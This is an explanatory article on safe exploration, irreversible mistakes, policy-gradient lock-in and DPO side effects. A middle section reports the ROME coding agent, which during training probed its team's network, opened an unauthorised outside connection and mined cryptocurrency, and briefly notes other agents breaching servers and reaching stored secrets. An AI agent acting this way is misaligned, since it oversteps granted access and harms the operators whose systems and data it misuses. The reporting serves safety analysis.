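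The 0.45 is the value of wasting one step and then returning to the familiar action. Since 0.455 is less than 0.5, the agent never tries the second action again. By the same arithmetic, a failure at step 9 or later is enough to end exploration. If the second action starts giving a reward of 1 at step 1,000, the agent will keep receiving 1/2 forever.

This example contains no trap, and the agent loses only half a point when a try fails. It stops exploring because of its beliefs and its discounting, so a Bayesian agent's reluctance to explore is not evidence that exploring is dangerous.

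*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an extreme case of this, which it calls a dogmatic prior. The prior can be built around any computable policy, however poor. For every possible world, it includes a copy that behaves identically while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. These copies get nearly all the initial probability. An agent that follows the policy never sees evidence against them, so it keeps following the policy unless the policy's expected value falls close to zero.

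### Why regret guarantees leave out traps

Regret is a stricter measure than asymptotic optimality because it compares the agent with what was possible from the beginning. If the agent pulls the fatal lever at the first step, its regret after T steps is T/2. This rules out the usual aim of sublinear regret, in which regret grows more slowly than T and the average loss per step tends to zero.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call the basic difficulty the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. No algorithm can do better than guess, and a wrong guess loses reward in proportion to T, the number of time steps.

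Standard theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake. In an ordinary bandit problem, rewards are bounded and a bad choice does not affect which options come next, so the learner can try each one and recover from the bad ones. In problems with changing states, theorists usually assume either that the agent can get from any state to any other or that it periodically returns to the start, as Gymnasium's cliff walker does after a fall. Leike and colleagues likewise needed to assume recoverability to prove sublinear regret for Thompson sampling.

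Cohen and colleagues compare the assumption that every mistake is recoverable with the common assumption that measurement noise follows a bell curve. Algorithms often do only slightly worse when the assumption about noise is slightly wrong, but an algorithm that assumes it can recover from every mistake can fail catastrophically when it makes one it can't recover from.

### Letting a mentor explore

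The same paper proposes an alternative agent, Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor, such as a human expert or a trusted existing system. The more information Mentee expects to gain from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. If its planning horizon stays bounded, then in the long run Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of handing over control falls to zero.

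The mentor need not be close to optimal, but the mentor's policy must be among those that Mentee considers possible, and people must trust the mentor not to cause the disaster they fear. The mentor takes actions instead of vetting the agent's proposals. Cohen and colleagues prefer this in complex settings because people may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions when an agent proposes it, even if they might never take it by accident themselves.

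They tested Mentee on a 10 by 10 grid with traps that deducted 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee let the mentor act on about 7 per cent of steps and scored higher on average than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents. Those three agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and nothing guarantees its safety when it acts alone, since it could still enter a trap after generalising badly.

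*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses that gap with an agent that plans for the worst case. The agent ranks possible worlds by probability and keeps the most likely ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those worlds. It asks a mentor to act when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every policy's worst-case expected reward is zero.

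Suppose the agent assigns 99 per cent probability to the world where the lever is good and 1 per cent to the world where it is fatal. An ordinary Bayesian agent pulls the lever. A pessimist with β = 0.95 may pull it too, because the good world alone accounts for more than 95 per cent of the probability. With β = 0.995, the pessimist must include the fatal world among those it considers, so it presses the button or lets the mentor choose.

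The main safety theorem concerns any event that has never happened before. It gives a lower bound on the probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time by its own choice:

1 − (1 − β)/w

Here w is the agent's initial probability for a copy of the true world in which the reward drops to 0 forever once the event occurs. The agent cannot distinguish the copy from the true world until the event happens, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps taking the copy into account. The proof that agents must try everything uses the opposite kind of copy, in which the reward stays at its maximum forever after the agent follows an untried plan.

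Designers do not need to describe the event, but it must be simple enough for the agent's models to compute. The mentor may still cause the event, so the theorem prevents a catastrophe only if the mentor would avoid it. The required pessimism can be severe. If w is one in a million, 99 per cent assurance requires β = 0.99999999. Starting with a long period in which the mentor leads could raise w considerably. Cohen and Hutter have no practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind, and they cite earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

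### Asking for help when a situation is unfamiliar

More recent work replaces beliefs about whole worlds with a simpler test of whether the current situation resembles one where the mentor has already answered. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) treats each step's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding it altogether. The agent never sees these chances and learns only from the mentor's answers. The aim is for the total difference between the agent's safety and the mentor's to approach zero as the planned number of steps grows.

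If an agent asks its mentor for help on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero, its chance of causing a catastrophe approaches 1 in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, where an answer in one gives no information about the others. An agent that seldom asks must guess in most sections, and the small risks from wrong guesses accumulate.

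It becomes possible if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless, and if advice carries over between similar situations. The second assumption, local generalisation, is

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

where μ(x, a) is the chance that action a avoids catastrophe in situation x, m(x) is the mentor's action there, and L is a constant. In other words, the mentor's answer for a similar situation is nearly as safe in this one. The agent follows its best guess at the mentor's policy if the mentor has recommended the same action in a nearby situation, and otherwise asks. The mentor can be imperfect, but the agent is then only about as safe as the mentor.

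Plaut and colleagues (2025) extend this to agents that must also earn reward in environments with traps. Regret is the gap between the agent's rewards and those the mentor would have earned from the same start, so it includes the full loss from falling into a trap that the mentor would have avoided. Regret and the number of questions both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, an agent running for a million steps would ask the mentor for help on about 3 per cent of them if n = 1, but on about 53 per cent if n = 10. The method also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, and the researchers say it is not ready for practical use.

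The guarantee can be stronger if the mentor does more. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 result by Kosoy in which the agent reaches optimal reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and always has some chance of taking the best one. That result requires a finite number of states, but a real agent may never meet exactly the same situation twice.

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that has no mentor but has already learned a policy that works in familiar situations. At each step, the agent either follows this policy, with a reward of at most 1 but no limit on the loss, or abstains for a reward of 0. They prove that an agent that always acts at the first step, however unfamiliar the situation, can have infinite expected regret. If every situation is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret, because the agent has no safe situation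 in which to start learning. Outside these two cases, a cautious agent achieves sublinear regret when situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution and similar situations bring similar rewards.

Abstaining takes the mentor's place here, so it must always be safe. Doing nothing may well be safe for a program that drafts payments, but it isn't safe when treating a newborn with failing lungs or driving a car in moving traffic.

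### What prior knowledge changes

No real system is guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment, so the theorem of Cohen and colleagues does not imply that any particular system will destroy itself. Real systems start with knowledge, and their designers are usually content if they perform well in a limited range of situations. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, so he could never rule out that he was missing something wonderful. The paper compares giving an agent a safe start to the way parents let children learn where they might break an arm but not a neck.

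Prior data would also help agents that can ask a mentor for help. Plaut and colleagues assume that their agent starts with no data, so it must ask the mentor enough questions to cover the space of situations. But an agent can infer the danger of an unfamiliar action from data about familiar ones only if the actions are alike in the ways that matter. An agent trained in a simulator, where every error is recoverable, faces the same difficulty once it is deployed. Plaut and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet new situations in use, and no one has yet found a reliable way to detect them.

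Language-model agents already act where mistakes can be permanent, sometimes even during training, as when the coding agent ROME misused its training servers. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) notes that deleting records, sending messages and completing financial transactions may be impossible to undo, and that an early irreversible action can limit every later correction. An agent can cause the same kind of damage by acting on a wrong assumption, even if it isn't exploring in the theorem's sense. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents know when to abstain. On one task where they should have abstained, leading models behaved in four different ways, only one of which counted as success. In such tasks, the reason to stop may appear only after the agent has started using its tools.

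## The ROME coding agent that misused its training servers

ROME is a coding agent, a language model that runs commands on a computer until it finishes a software task. A team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba built it. *Let It Flow* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that during reinforcement learning the agent probed the team's internal network, opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and used the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency.

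These acts did not require a leading model. ROME has 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and uses only 3 billion of them at a time. It solved 57.4 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, solved 69.6 per cent.

### Training on software tests

In each training episode, the model receives a task and writes text that ends in a tool call, such as a command to run a program. It receives the output, writes the next call, and repeats this for many turns. Software tests then check the finished work. Wang and colleagues began with about 60,000 candidate tasks and kept about 2,000 of moderate difficulty. They hid the test files until scoring so that the model could not write code just to fit them.

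The reward is positive only if the work passes every test. The update rule then shares the credit among the tool calls:

G = γ^Δ × R

Here R is the final reward, Δ is the number of calls between a given call and the end, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ were 0.95, a call ten steps before the end would get about 60 per cent as much credit as the last call. In a successful episode, the update makes the credited calls more likely whether or not they helped.

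Each task ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should contain the damage if an agent crashes or ruins its files. The sandbox software also limited each task's network access and could run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once.

### The firewall alarms

Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. The team first suspected badly configured network controls or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs, so the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. In the logs of those episodes, the team found that the agent had issued the commands that led to the traffic.

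This is good evidence that the commands came from the agent and not from a separate intruder. The team did not publish the logs or say how many episodes were involved. The paper also does not explain whether the agent defeated the sandbox's network limits or the limits had a gap.

Wang and colleagues stress that the acts were "not requested by the task prompts and were not required for task completion". The acts did nothing for the agent's objective, unlike, for example, breaking into a server to fetch a file it needed. The team also calls them "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning. In AI safety, "instrumental" usually means useful for reaching a goal, and the paper offers no evidence that the agent used the money or the extra access for anything.

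The mining took computing power away from training and raised its cost, though the team gives no amounts. *跟美國模型一起學壞？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of a Reuters report, adds that security systems detected and blocked the activity. The outside connection was potentially more serious because it could bypass the controls on incoming traffic. Wasted computing time is a limited loss, but nobody can take back leaked data, so the risk from the connection is closer to the traps in the previous section.

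The case drew wide attention only in March 2026, through the Axios article *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*. The team and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Axios's request for comment. A post on X, which some readers took to be Alibaba's reply, gave a milder account in which the agent was investigating unusually high processor use on a server and simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process, all inside an isolated sandbox. This is hard to reconcile with the outbound traffic that the firewall caught. It would also mean that the agent mined because it misread its task, whereas the paper describes the mining as unrelated to any task.

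### New training data

The team reviewed its logs and grouped the problems it found under safety and security, controllability, and trustworthiness. It then built training tasks with hidden hazards. In a code-editing task, for example, the instructions, files or tools might encourage the agent to change protected system files as a shortcut. The team produced example solutions that avoided the hazards and used them in later training. Axios reports that the team also tightened the restrictions on the model.

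It is unclear how well this worked. The paper's benchmarks cover coding, tool use and general agent tasks, but do not measure whether unauthorised acts became rarer. The team also designed the new tasks to tempt the agent, whereas it says the original prompts contained no instructions to tunnel or mine.

### Three possible causes

Random exploration with powerful tools may explain the violations. A language model picks each piece of text at random according to its probabilities, so it occasionally does something unlikely. With 10,000 sandboxes running, a behaviour with a 1 in 10,000 chance per episode would turn up about once per round. That fits violations that came and went without a clear pattern. But mining takes a series of commands that work together, and purely random moves like the cliff walker's would almost never produce one. Chance may explain why the agent began an unlikely series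 of actions, but the model must already have been able to carry it out.

The reward may also have contributed, because it did not depend on side effects. An episode that passed every test while mining would have received the same reward as one that passed without mining, and the update would then have made the mining commands more likely too. However, the reward gave the agent no reason to start mining. It may never have reinforced the mining, because the team threw out episodes whose rewards it considered unreliable, including those with repeated illegal tool calls, and the mining episodes may have been among them.

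Amodei and colleagues count an objective that ignores a side effect as a wrong objective. It is less clear whether ROME's reward was wrong in this sense. A policy that always passes the tests gets the maximum reward whether or not it also mines cryptocurrency, so perfect optimisation could produce either kind of policy.

The third possible cause is earlier training. Before reinforcement learning, ROME trained on code from about a million software repositories and on some 300 billion tokens (fragments of words) of example runs that stronger models had generated in sandboxes. The team also drew tasks from developer forums, including system administration tasks, which routinely involve remote connections. ROME then trained on more than a million further examples. The team filtered this material mainly for errors, loops and failed tool calls, although human reviewers also checked a sample for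 safety. A model trained this way could well be able to open a connection or run a miner, and a reward that depends only on test results would do little to discourage it. Still, the team doesn't report finding such acts in the earlier data.

It isn't certain which model acted. Wang and colleagues attribute the acts to reinforcement learning and cite records from it, but they describe the incident while explaining how they collected training data, much of which came from other models. If one of those models was responsible, ROME's earlier training would be irrelevant.

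These explanations are compatible. The agent may have learned the skill in earlier training and first used it through random sampling, after which the reward did nothing to discourage it from trying again. I think earlier training best explains why the agent did these particular things, since neither chance nor a test score could teach an agent to mine cryptocurrency from scratch.

### Figures that would decide between them

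The reward that the mining episodes earned, and their frequency over the course of training, would help to separate these causes.

| Main cause | Test results of the mining episodes | Frequency over training |
|---|---|---|
| random exploration | no better than in other episodes | follows the randomness of the sampling |
| reward that ignored side effects | often passed, and the update used them | rises |
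| earlier training | no better than in other episodes | present from the start, then roughly steady |

Wang and colleagues publish neither figure. They say the violations had no clear pattern in time, but this describes when the alarms arrived, not the rate per episode.

Training with a different reward would also help identify the cause, but a penalty for unauthorised network use would not be enough, because it could suppress a habit the model already had before this training as easily as a behaviour the reward had strengthened. Running the starting model on the same tasks without updating it would be more informative, because the reward could not have caused any mining that occurred then. The paper reports neither experiment. A later section describes such tests in general.

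### Refusals after training with checkable rewards

Other evidence suggests that this kind of training can leave a model's safe behavior intact. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, such as whether a math answer is right or code runs correctly. They compared six trained Qwen2.5 models, each with 7 or 32 billion parameters, with their starting versions. Most of the six were trained with GRPO, which scores each sampled answer against other answers to the same prompt.

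The researchers gave the models 1,418 prompts from five collections, covering hate speech, physical danger and other harmful subjects. One automatic grader scored each reply from 0 (safe) to 4 (most harmful), and another judged whether it was harmful. After reinforcement learning, the average score fell by 0.02 and the share of harmful replies fell by about 3 percentage points. In two models trained by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers, the average score rose by 0.83 and the share of harmful replies by about 25 percentage points. Other teams had trained those two models on different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

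The averages also combine increases and decreases. On the largest collection, the share of harmful replies from the 32-billion-parameter model rose from 9.9 to 15.7 per cent after reinforcement learning. For one of the smaller mathematics models, the share fell from 62.6 to 38.0 per cent, a large improvement, though the model still often gives harmful answers.

Cho and colleagues explain the overall result with a formula. Their training maximises the reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting model. If r is one of the routes that an answer can take, the best policy gives it the probability

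p*(r) = p₀(r) × exp(g(r)/β) / Z

where p₀(r) is its probability in the starting model, g(r) is its chance of success, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two routes with the same chance of success therefore keep the same relative odds. If success and safety are statistically independent, training leaves the share of safe answers unchanged.

The same reasoning implies that training can preserve a bad habit. Suppose an agent mines in 1 episode in 10,000. If mining doesn't affect whether it passes the tests, the rate is the same at the optimum. But suppose episodes with mining pass twice as often as the others, perhaps because the agent is more resourceful in them. Then the rate approaches 1 in 5,000 as β shrinks, even though mining earns no reward. ROME's published update rule has no such penalty, so the formula only illustrates how a habit could survive.

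Refusal tests would probably have missed ROME's behaviour. They present a harmful request and grade the written reply, but none of ROME's tasks asked it to mine, so it had nothing to refuse. Cho and colleagues tested only text replies, without tools, and only finished models, so their tests would not cover behaviour during training. Such tests can also miss rare acts. Even if a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of misbehaving on every prompt, a test of 1,418 prompts would detect the behaviour only about 13 per cent of the time.

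### Later disclosures

The closest later disclosures by developers concern agents being tested. *Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior* (Amir, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Chinese company Tencent admitted that agents it was testing had made more than 2,600 attempts in 11 days to get past the defences of Alibaba's map service. The agents were trying to find out which gate visitors to a zoo use. Unlike ROME's mining, these attempts were at least meant to gather information.

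OpenAI's agents did more damage during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026), the agents ran code on 41 servers belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they reached hundreds of stored secrets.

Regulators have begun to address such behaviour. InternetUA's *Брехня, фальсифікації та майнінг* (2026) reports that China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September 2026, calls for blocking abnormal acts by agents, including unauthorised access and exploiting weaknesses in isolated environments.

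## A two-option problem in which the update rule locks in the worse choice

The causes of ROME's behaviour are hard to separate, but a bandit problem with two options and fixed rewards is simple enough to isolate the effect of the update rule. One option always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, so the reward has no noise and omits no side effects. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) proves that a widely used type of learner can still end up permanently choosing the option that gives 0.

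One unlucky trial misled the greedy learner described earlier, but in this problem every reward is accurate. The learner in this problem pulls the worse option, receives a reward of 0, and becomes more likely to pull it again.

### The policy gradient and its baseline

Unlike Q-learning and Sarsa, policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. With two options, a single parameter θ is enough, and the chance of choosing the better option is

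p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

At θ = 0 the two options are equally likely. A large positive θ makes the better option nearly certain, and a large negative θ makes the worse one nearly certain.

The learner tries to move θ in the direction that raises the expected reward, J = Σ π(a) r(a), where π(a) is the probability of option a and r(a) is its reward. The slope of J is

dJ/dθ = Σ r(a) × dπ(a)/dθ = Σ π(a) × r(a) × d log π(a)/dθ

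The second form holds because the slope of log π(a) is the slope of π(a) divided by π(a). It is an average over the options the policy would choose, so the learner can estimate it from one pull. After choosing option a and receiving r, it updates

θ ← θ + α (r − b) × d log π(a)/dθ

where α is the step size and b is the baseline. Designers subtract a baseline because estimates from single pulls are noisy, and a good baseline reduces the noise. It does not change the average, as long as b does not depend on which option the learner has just pulled. Its total contribution is

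Σ π(a) × b × d log π(a)/dθ = b × Σ dπ(a)/dθ = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1, so their slopes cancel. (GRPO also subtracts a baseline, before a normalisation step that causes problems of its own.)

Chung and colleagues studied the natural policy gradient, which also divides each step by p(1 − p), a measure of how strongly θ affects the policy. Without this division, the steps shrink as the policy approaches certainty. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) showed in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* that if the learner knows the exact gradient, its shortfall shrinks exponentially with the number of steps t under the natural gradient, but only like 1/t under the ordinary method. Two popular algorithms, TRPO and PPO, build on the natural gradient.

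For rewards of 1 and 0, the natural-gradient steps are

- after the better option: α (1 − b) / p
- after the worse option: α b / (1 − p)

Weighting each step by its probability gives an average of α(1 − b) + αb = α, whatever the baseline. But the individual steps can differ a great deal. With p = 1/2 and α = 1, they are:

| Baseline | Step after the better option | Step after the worse option | Average step |
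|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +4 | −2 | +1 |
| 0.5 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | −2 | +4 | +1 |

With a baseline of 0.5, pulling either option makes the better one more likely. With a baseline of −1, pulling either option, even the worse one, makes it more likely to be chosen again, because a reward of 0 is higher than −1. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. With a baseline of 2, the learner is non-committal, meaning each pull makes it less likely to repeat that choice. The updates for −1 and 2 have the same average and variance, so the amount of noise cannot explain their different outcomes.

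A baseline of −1, which may look odd, gives exactly the same updates as setting the rewards at 2 and 1 and using no baseline. Adding 1 to both rewards does not change which option is better, so the objective is still correct.

### How the worse option wins

Suppose the learner starts at θ = −1, where it has a 73 per cent chance of pulling the worse option, with a baseline of −1 and a step size of 1. If it pulls the worse option, the chance of pulling it again rises to 91 per cent. Three more such pulls raise the chance to 97, 99 and then 99.6 per cent. The probability of pulling the worse option every time is the product 0.73 × 0.91 × 0.97 × …, and these factors approach 1 so quickly that the infinite product stays well above zero.

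For a starting point θ₀ of 0 or less and a negative baseline, Chung and colleagues give this lower bound:

P(worse option forever) ≥ (1 − e^(θ₀)) × (1 − e^(θ₀ + αb))^(−1/(αb))

With θ₀ = −1 and b = −1, a step size of 0.1 gives

0.632 × 0.667^10 ≈ 0.011

or about 1 per cent, and a step size of 1 gives

0.632 × 0.865 ≈ 0.547

or about 55 per cent. Multiplying out the actual probabilities gives about 4.8 and 64 per cent, so the bound holds in both cases. It can fail slightly elsewhere, because the published proof replaces a sum with an integral that starts one step too late. At θ₀ = −5 and a step size of 1, for instance, the formula gives 99.1 per cent and the true figure is 98.9.

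The average step is still +α in a stuck run, because a very rare, very large step outweighs the many small steps in the wrong direction. When p has fallen to 0.001, a pull of the better option would raise θ by 2,000α, while each pull of the worse option lowers it by about α. But the better option has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being pulled. That chance shrinks with every pull of the worse option, and many runs never pull the better option after that point.

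Each pull of the worse option adds one point of regret, so expected regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. At a step size of 1 in the example above, it is at least 0.64 points per round, however long the learner runs.

Chung and colleagues also simulated the problem with a baseline of −1, using 100 runs of 200 steps for each of three step sizes. The share of runs that ended on the worse option rose with the step size, from 5 to 14 to 22 per cent. Larger step sizes also made the learner settle sooner, so a designer who judged progress by how quickly the policy became stable would have preferred the setting that failed most often.

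### When less noise makes things worse

With two options, a designer could avoid the problem by choosing the baseline that minimizes variance, 1 − p, which makes both possible steps exactly +α and so removes all noise. Chung and colleagues show that if the baseline stays more than 1 below this value, the learner can lock in the worse option. If it stays within 1 on either side, the learner converges to the better option. If it stays 1 or more above, they prove only that θ will at some point exceed any given level, and it may fall back afterwards.

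With three options, minimising variance no longer guarantees that the learner settles on the best one. Suppose the rewards are 1, 0.7 and 0, and the learner starts with equal probabilities. The baseline that minimises the variance of the gradient is the average reward, about 0.57. The middle option's reward is higher than that, so choosing it makes it more likely to be chosen again. As its probability rises, the baseline falls towards 0.5, and the option's reward stays above it. Chung and colleagues prove that the learner has a positive probability of choosing the middle option forever.

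A baseline of 0.85 would increase variance but guarantee success. Only the best option has a reward above 0.85, so pulling it makes it more likely to be pulled again, while pulling either of the others makes that option less likely. Any baseline between the best and second-best rewards has this effect. However, choosing such a baseline requires the designer to know roughly what those two rewards are, which a learner usually has to find out.

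The researchers ran the same problem from an unfavourable start, with only about a 0.6 per cent chance of choosing the best option. Some of the 15 runs with the least-variance baseline ended on the middle option, as did some with a baseline 0.5 lower. With a baseline 0.5 higher, which has the same variance as the lower one, every run found the best option. But in 40 runs from equal probabilities, the least-variance baseline performed very well, so the failure the theorem allows may be rare from that start.

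### Learning from its own choices

Chung and colleagues trace the failure to on-policy sampling, in which the training data comes from the policy being trained. A bad update makes the policy more likely to pick the worse option, so the next observation probably comes from that option too and leads to another bad update.

The loop breaks if a separate behaviour policy chooses the options. The learner then divides each update by the probability with which the behaviour policy chose that option, so that rarely chosen options still get their proper weight. If ε_t is the lowest probability that the behaviour policy gives to any option at step t, the natural gradient converges to the best option with any bounded baseline, provided that

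t × ε_t² → ∞

A constant minimum probability, as in ε-greedy sampling, meets this condition. The minimum can also shrink, as long as it does so more slowly than 1/√t. The locked-in learner violates the condition badly because its probability of trying the better option falls exponentially.

With this remedy, the learner again loses reward by exploring. With two options and ε_t = t^(−0.4), which shrinks slowly enough for the remedy to work, the learner would still pull the worse option at least about 400 times in the first 10,000 rounds.

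Another common remedy adds a bonus for keeping the policy random. The bonus prevents the policy from becoming nearly certain of a bad option, but it also changes the objective, so the learner can no longer converge fully to the best option.

### How fast a learner can safely commit

Mei and colleagues defined a measure of committal behaviour called the committal rate. Suppose a learner draws the same option at every step. The committal rate of its update rule for that option is the largest power k (strictly, the upper limit of such powers) for which the combined probability of all the other options shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^k, where t is the number of steps. They proved that a learner can be certain of reaching the best option only if this rate is at most 1 for every worse option.

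Two products show why the limit is 1. If the chance of trying something else at step t is 1/(t + 1), the chance of never doing so is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … = 0

so the learner is certain to try another option eventually. If the chance is 1/(t + 1)², the product is

3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … = 1/2

and half of all runs never try anything else. The Michigan urn was just on the safe side, because the chance of conventional care fell only as 1/(t + 1) while ECMO kept succeeding. Without the stopping rule, an infant would eventually have drawn it again.

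The natural gradient without a baseline has an infinite committal rate when all rewards are positive, because the probabilities of the other options shrink exponentially. The ordinary policy gradient has a rate of exactly 1. A low rate does not guarantee learning, since a learner that never updates its policy has a rate of 0.

Mei and colleagues also showed that, for a broad class of on-policy methods with no outside information about which option is best, a learner that is certain to find the best option cannot converge faster than 1/t, so any learner that can converge faster has some chance of settling on a worse option. They suggest this helps explain why practical algorithms give such different results with different random seeds.

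Engineers can run a fast algorithm several times and keep the best result. If each run had a 22 per cent chance of failing, three independent runs would all fail only about 1 per cent of the time. This is easy to do in a simulator but harder to justify in a clinic, where each run would involve patients.

### A baseline that follows the policy

Mei, Chung, Thomas and others later found that subtracting the state value as a baseline makes the natural gradient reliable (*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, 2023). In a bandit problem, the state value is the current policy's average reward. With rewards of 1 and 0, this baseline equals p, which lies between 0 and 1, so both possible steps favour the better option.

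With more than two options, pulling a mediocre one can still make it more likely if its reward exceeds the current average. But as the policy concentrates on that option, the average approaches the option's own reward, and the difference r − b shrinks towards zero. The committal rate falls from infinity to 1, so the learner continues to try the alternatives. The paper proves that the learner converges to the best option with probability 1, at a rate of 1/t. The variance of the updates is unbounded with or without this baseline, so lower variance cannot explain why the baseline works.

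The guarantee assumes that the learner knows the true average reward of its policy, which real systems have to estimate. When rewards are noisy, the proof also uses a step size calculated from the true rewards. And convergence can take a very long time. In one simulation with 20 options and heavy noise, the best option had an average reward of 0.97 and the second best had 0.95. The learner started with an 88 per cent chance of choosing the second best and stayed near that option for about 8 million steps before it moved to the best one.

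### Slower methods and limited time

The ordinary policy gradient avoids permanent lock-in because its updates shrink as the probability of choosing one option approaches 1. Chung and colleagues proved that with two options and suitably decreasing step sizes, the method converges to the better one with any baseline. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the guarantee to any number of options with different average rewards and to any constant step size.

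These results describe what happens given unlimited time. In simulations by Chung and colleagues, some runs of the ordinary method with a low baseline ended before reaching the best option. In *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for bandits?*, Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found a sharp threshold for the step size in problems with two options. Regret grows only with the logarithm of time when the step size is below the threshold, but can grow much faster when it is above.

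Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, constructed a harder case, in which two good options differ by a small amount Δ and many others are worse by about 1. As the learner quickly moves probability away from the bad options, random noise puts one of the good ones ahead, and that lead makes it gain probability faster. By the time the bad options have negligible probability, one of the good ones has nearly all of it, and it may be the slightly worse one. Unless the step size is below roughly Δ², regret grows linearly with the number of rounds, even over a very long period.

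In Lattimore's simulations Δ was 0.002, so the step size would have to be a few millionths. The loss is small, because a learner stuck on the second-best option gives up only 0.002 per round. The proof covers a continuous-time approximation of the algorithm, but simulations of the usual step-by-step version behave the same way. In simulations, the problem also seems to disappear when there are only three options. In *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), Lattimore proves that sufficiently small steps keep regret low in the step-by-step version too, but calls the required step size "disappointing".

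### Evidence from larger problems

Most of these proofs concern policies with a separate parameter for each option. Mei and others extended the value-baseline result to problems with many states, but still with a separate parameter for every action in every state. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) allows options to share parameters if the features that describe the options meet certain conditions. None of these proofs covers large neural networks, where a single update can change the probabilities of many different actions at once.

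Chung and colleagues therefore ran experiments on a larger problem. Their agent started in one room of a four-room grid. The two adjacent rooms contained goals worth 0.3 and 0.6, and the farthest room contained a goal worth 1. Using the natural gradient, they compared baselines at equal distances above and below the least-variance value, averaging over 50 runs. With low baselines, the agent's policy became nearly fixed sooner, and the agent often earned less. When the baseline was 1 below the least-variance value, the agent settled on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. With higher baselines, the agent earned more, but its policy did not fully converge to the best route.

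The ordinary policy gradient gave less consistent results in the same grid. Moving the baseline up or down by a fixed amount made little difference. When the researchers scaled the change to the size of the updates, higher baselines kept the policy more varied, as expected, but the agent earned less reward. Chung and colleagues say they do not fully understand why the two methods differ.

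## Training a model to refuse harmful requests and getting fewer refusals

A single update to a language model also changes the probabilities of responses that nobody has judged. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trained two chat models solely to refuse harmful requests, and both then refused fewer of them. On the training requests, the refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT.

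The training method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better.

### A loss that depends only on a gap

DPO is a shortcut for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer. They then train the language model to maximise that reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the language model as it stood before this stage. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, retrace how DPO merges the two stages. The best policy in the second stage has the same form as in the formula of Cho and colleagues, and solving that formula for the reward gives

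r(y) = β log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z

where r(y) is the reward of response y, and π(y) and π_ref(y) are its probabilities under the policy and the reference model. As before, β is the strength of the penalty and Z is the scaling constant. Any policy therefore implies a reward for every response. The usual model of preferences puts the chance that people prefer response y⁺ to response y⁻ at σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The subtraction removes Z, which would be impractical to compute. DPO then makes the recorded preferences as likely as possible by minimising

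Loss = −log σ( β [ log π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻) ] )

At the start of training, the model equals its reference, so the term in square brackets is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. The loss falls whenever that term grows. This can happen because the preferred response becomes more likely, but also because both responses become less likely and the dispreferred one falls faster.

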